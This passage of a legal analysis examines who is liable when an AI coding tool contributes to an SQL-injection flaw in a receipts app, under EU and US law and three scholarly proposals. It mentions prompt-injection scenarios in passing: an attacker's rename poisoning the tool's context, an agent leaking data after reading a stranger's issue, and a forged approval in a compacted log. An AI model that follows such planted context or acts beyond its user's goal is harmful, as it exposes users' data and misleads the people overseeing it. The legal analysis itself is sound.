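The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (2024/2847) sets security rules for hardware and software products. Regulators can fine manufacturers up to €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Act covers the receipts app, including the server functions it needs, and coding tools that people install on their computers. Under the text adopted in 2024, most of its duties begin on December 11, 2027, but duties to report attacks began on September 11, 2026.

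These reporting duties also apply to products that were already on sale, and they apply whether a person or a model wrote the code. When the company learns that the thief is exploiting the flaw, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

From December 2027, manufacturers must also take care when they build third-party components, including open-source ones, into a product, and must keep a list of at least the main components. A package recommended by a coding tool clearly falls under this rule. A function written by the tool is less obviously a component, but the manufacturer is still responsible for the security of the whole product.

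The Act doesn't itself give customers a right to compensation. But it could help the teacher's product liability claim, because a court must presume a defect if a product doesn't meet a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. The Act will prohibit selling products with known exploitable vulnerabilities, but the company didn't know about this flaw when it released the app. She would need to find another breach, such as a failure to test the product regularly.

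### Negligence and economic loss in the United States

In the United States, the customers' most obvious claim against the company is negligence. They would have to show that the company owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and thereby caused a loss the law recognises. Failing to test a search feature for SQL injection is good evidence of carelessness, whoever wrote the code.

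The main obstacle to a negligence claim is that American courts often refuse to award damages for purely economic loss, which is financial harm that doesn't result from an injury or damage to property. They expect people to deal with such risks in contracts. The bakery's uncollected debts look like purely economic loss unless a court treats the erased invoices as damaged property, and the law on that is unsettled.

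The rule varies between states and has exceptions. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court allowed employees to sue their employer over stolen personal data even though their losses were financial, because the employer's duty to protect the data didn't come from a contract. The teacher could make a similar argument about her bank details, but courts in other states may not accept it.

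Gabison and Xian explain that US law usually makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, which means an injured person doesn't have to prove carelessness and can sue any company in the supply chain. When the alleged defect is in the design, though, some courts also consider whether the manufacturer could have chosen a safer alternative. If a service caused the harm, the injured person usually has to prove negligence.

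Software has features of both a product and a service. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) quotes an influential summary of US product liability law that describes a product as "tangible personal property". Gabison and Xian think AI agents become more like services as they become more autonomous. Even if a court decided that the app or the coding tool was a product, the limits on economic loss would usually still apply.

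In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims over a chatbot app to proceed in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, but only where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. That case involved a teenager's death, so the limits on suing for purely economic loss weren't an obstacle. The best-known lawsuit over AI-written code, *Doe v. GitHub*, began in 2022 and concerns copyright and open-source licences, not security. The bakery can't learn much from either case about whether it could recover its losses.

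Gabison and Xian also discuss how someone who delegates work to an AI agent can be negligent, either by choosing the agent carelessly or by failing to supervise it. The company could be liable for careless selection if it adopted a tool without checking its known weaknesses, and for poor supervision if it let an agent release code unreviewed. It is harder to determine how much supervision is reasonable. Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that ordinary monitoring will work well for agents that act very quickly and make decisions people can't interpret.

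### California's AB 316

A company facing a negligence claim in California cannot defend itself solely by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) explains that AB 316, a law from October 2025, bars this defence for anyone who developed, modified or used the AI system.

If the customers sued in California, the law would not let the company, the vendor or the model provider avoid liability by saying that the model had chosen to write the flaw. Each could still argue that it hadn't caused the harm, that the harm wasn't foreseeable, or that someone else was at fault.

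The attacker matters more under US law than under the EU's directive. A US defendant can argue that a later crime broke the link between its carelessness and the harm. That argument usually fails if the crime was foreseeable, so the company would be unlikely to escape liability because of the theft. The vendor would have a somewhat better argument about the renaming, at least about the particular name.

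### How three proposals would divide the liability

Some scholars think existing law needs a better method for dividing liability when people and AI agents act together. Yao proposes using a session log to examine the step that caused the harm. The log should show whether a person set an overall goal, whether a chain of subgoals connects that goal to the harmful step, whether the agent had permission, and whether it took a high-risk action without confirmation.

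In the receipts case, the tool made a recommendation and the developer accepted it. Yao compares this to a professional relying on a consultant. The professional must question the advice, but the consultant may be liable for hiding information needed to judge it. The developer should have noticed the injectable query, so the company would bear part of the loss. If the tool concealed which files had shaped the suggestion, the vendor might bear some too. A court could also decide that inline completion is just a tool under the developer's control, and Yao would then apply ordinary product liability law.

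The result changes if an agent wrote and released the feature on its own. The developer using the agent would then have chosen the goal while the agent chose the means, and Yao would be more inclined to hold the agent's developer or deployer liable. If a stranger's issue caused the agent to leak data, no chain of subgoals would connect the leak to the user's goal. Yao calls this "autonomous drift" and would hold the agent's developer strictly liable.

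That label fits poisoned context badly, because the agent misbehaved after someone manipulated it. None of Yao's four example cases involves an attacker. Relying on logs is also risky, because a court might read only a compacted summary that contains a forged approval.

Mukherjee and Chang propose a graph of how people, organisations and AI systems affected one another. Courts would use an AI system's observable features as evidence about the people behind it. For example, they would treat its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, and its safety design as a proxy for the care its makers took. The graph would help divide responsibility among developers, companies that fine-tune or deploy models, and users.

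This approach deals with the attacker more easily. The graph for the receipts case would run from the attacker's rename through the harness and the model to the developer and the company. Mukherjee and Chang draw partly on the innocent-agent doctrine, under which someone who gets an unwitting person to commit a crime is guilty of it. This fits the attacker's use of the developer quite well. The vendor's share would depend on its safety design, such as whether the harness tracked where text came from. But using the graph would still require evidence that the rename caused the flaw.

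In *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, Burgess (2026) offers a much simpler rule based on Promise Theory, a way of modelling cooperation between independent parties. His "Downstream Principle" holds that whoever accepts and acts on an output is responsible for doing so. Under this principle, the company is responsible for the flaw because it accepted the suggestion.

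The rule is easy to apply, but it is too harsh on people who can't inspect what they accept. The teacher is further downstream than the company, and Burgess writes that end users have final responsibility for using the whole chain of services. Taken literally, that would make her responsible for trusting an app whose code she couldn't see. Burgess allows negligence to shift the balance and says that the agent must protect the end user from harm, but these exceptions make the rule much less simple.

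### Who loses if the log is missing

The customers can often win against the company without a log of the coding session, because the flaw is in the released app and an expert can demonstrate it. The log matters much more in a claim against the tool vendor, where someone has to show what the tool sent to the model and how that led to the flaw.

That log may have existed only briefly. According to Microsoft's *GitHub Offerings*, the terms for Copilot's business plans, GitHub deletes prompts sent from the code editor once it has generated the suggestions. It keeps prompts sent from tools outside the editor, such as the command-line version, and prompts in some customised setups. If the developer used Copilot in the editor, GitHub would normally have deleted its copy of the prompt before the developer committed the code.

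Under the Product Liability Directive, missing prompts probably hurt the claimant more than the vendor. The duty to disclose covers only evidence the vendor has, so a vendor that routinely deletes prompts isn't withholding them. The claimant could still ask the court to presume a defect because proving one is technically difficult, but she would have to show that a defect was likely. A vendor that keeps detailed logs is more likely to have to hand over damaging evidence, which gives vendors a bad incentive to keep fewer records.

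The Cyber Resilience Act could partly correct it. From December 2027, products will have to record relevant internal activity, such as access to data, where the manufacturer's risk assessment calls for it, though users must be able to opt out. The Act doesn't specify whether a coding tool's records must include what it put into the prompt. If regulators decided they must, a tool without such records would break a mandatory rule, and claimants might be able to use that to show that the tool was defective.

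US federal courts can penalise a party for losing electronic evidence, but only if it should have kept the evidence because it expected a lawsuit. The most serious penalties, such as telling the jury to assume that the lost evidence was unfavourable, require proof that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence. Routine deletion months before anyone discovers the flaw wouldn't meet that standard, so the missing log would again usually hurt the claimant's case.

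Yao would reverse this. If the vendor controlled the logging, missing or selective logs would count as evidence of a defective design and could shift the burden of proof to the vendor. This would give vendors a good reason to keep records. But deleting prompts also protects customers' code and passwords, and many companies would choose it. It would be fairer to penalise a vendor that offered no way to keep the records than one whose customer declined to keep them.

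| Rule | Customers against the company | Claim against the tool vendor |
|---|---|---|
| Product Liability Directive | Little effect, since the flaw is in the app | Usually hurts the claimant; hurts the vendor if it has the log and withholds it |
| US negligence | Can hide how carefully the company checked the code | Usually hurts the claimant |
| Yao's proposal | Hurts the company if it controlled the logging | Hurts the vendor if it controlled the logging |
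| Mukherjee and Chang's proposal | Little effect on proving the flaw | Hurts the claimant, who can't show how the rename led to the flaw |
| Burgess's proposal | Little effect, since the company accepted the code | Hurts the company, which remains responsible |

The company's records can help or hurt its case. A stored prompt might support its claim against the vendor, while a log showing that the developer approved 300 lines after four seconds would help the bakery prove negligence. Once the company learns of the theft, it should expect a lawsuit. In a US court, deleting that log could then hurt its case more than the log itself would.
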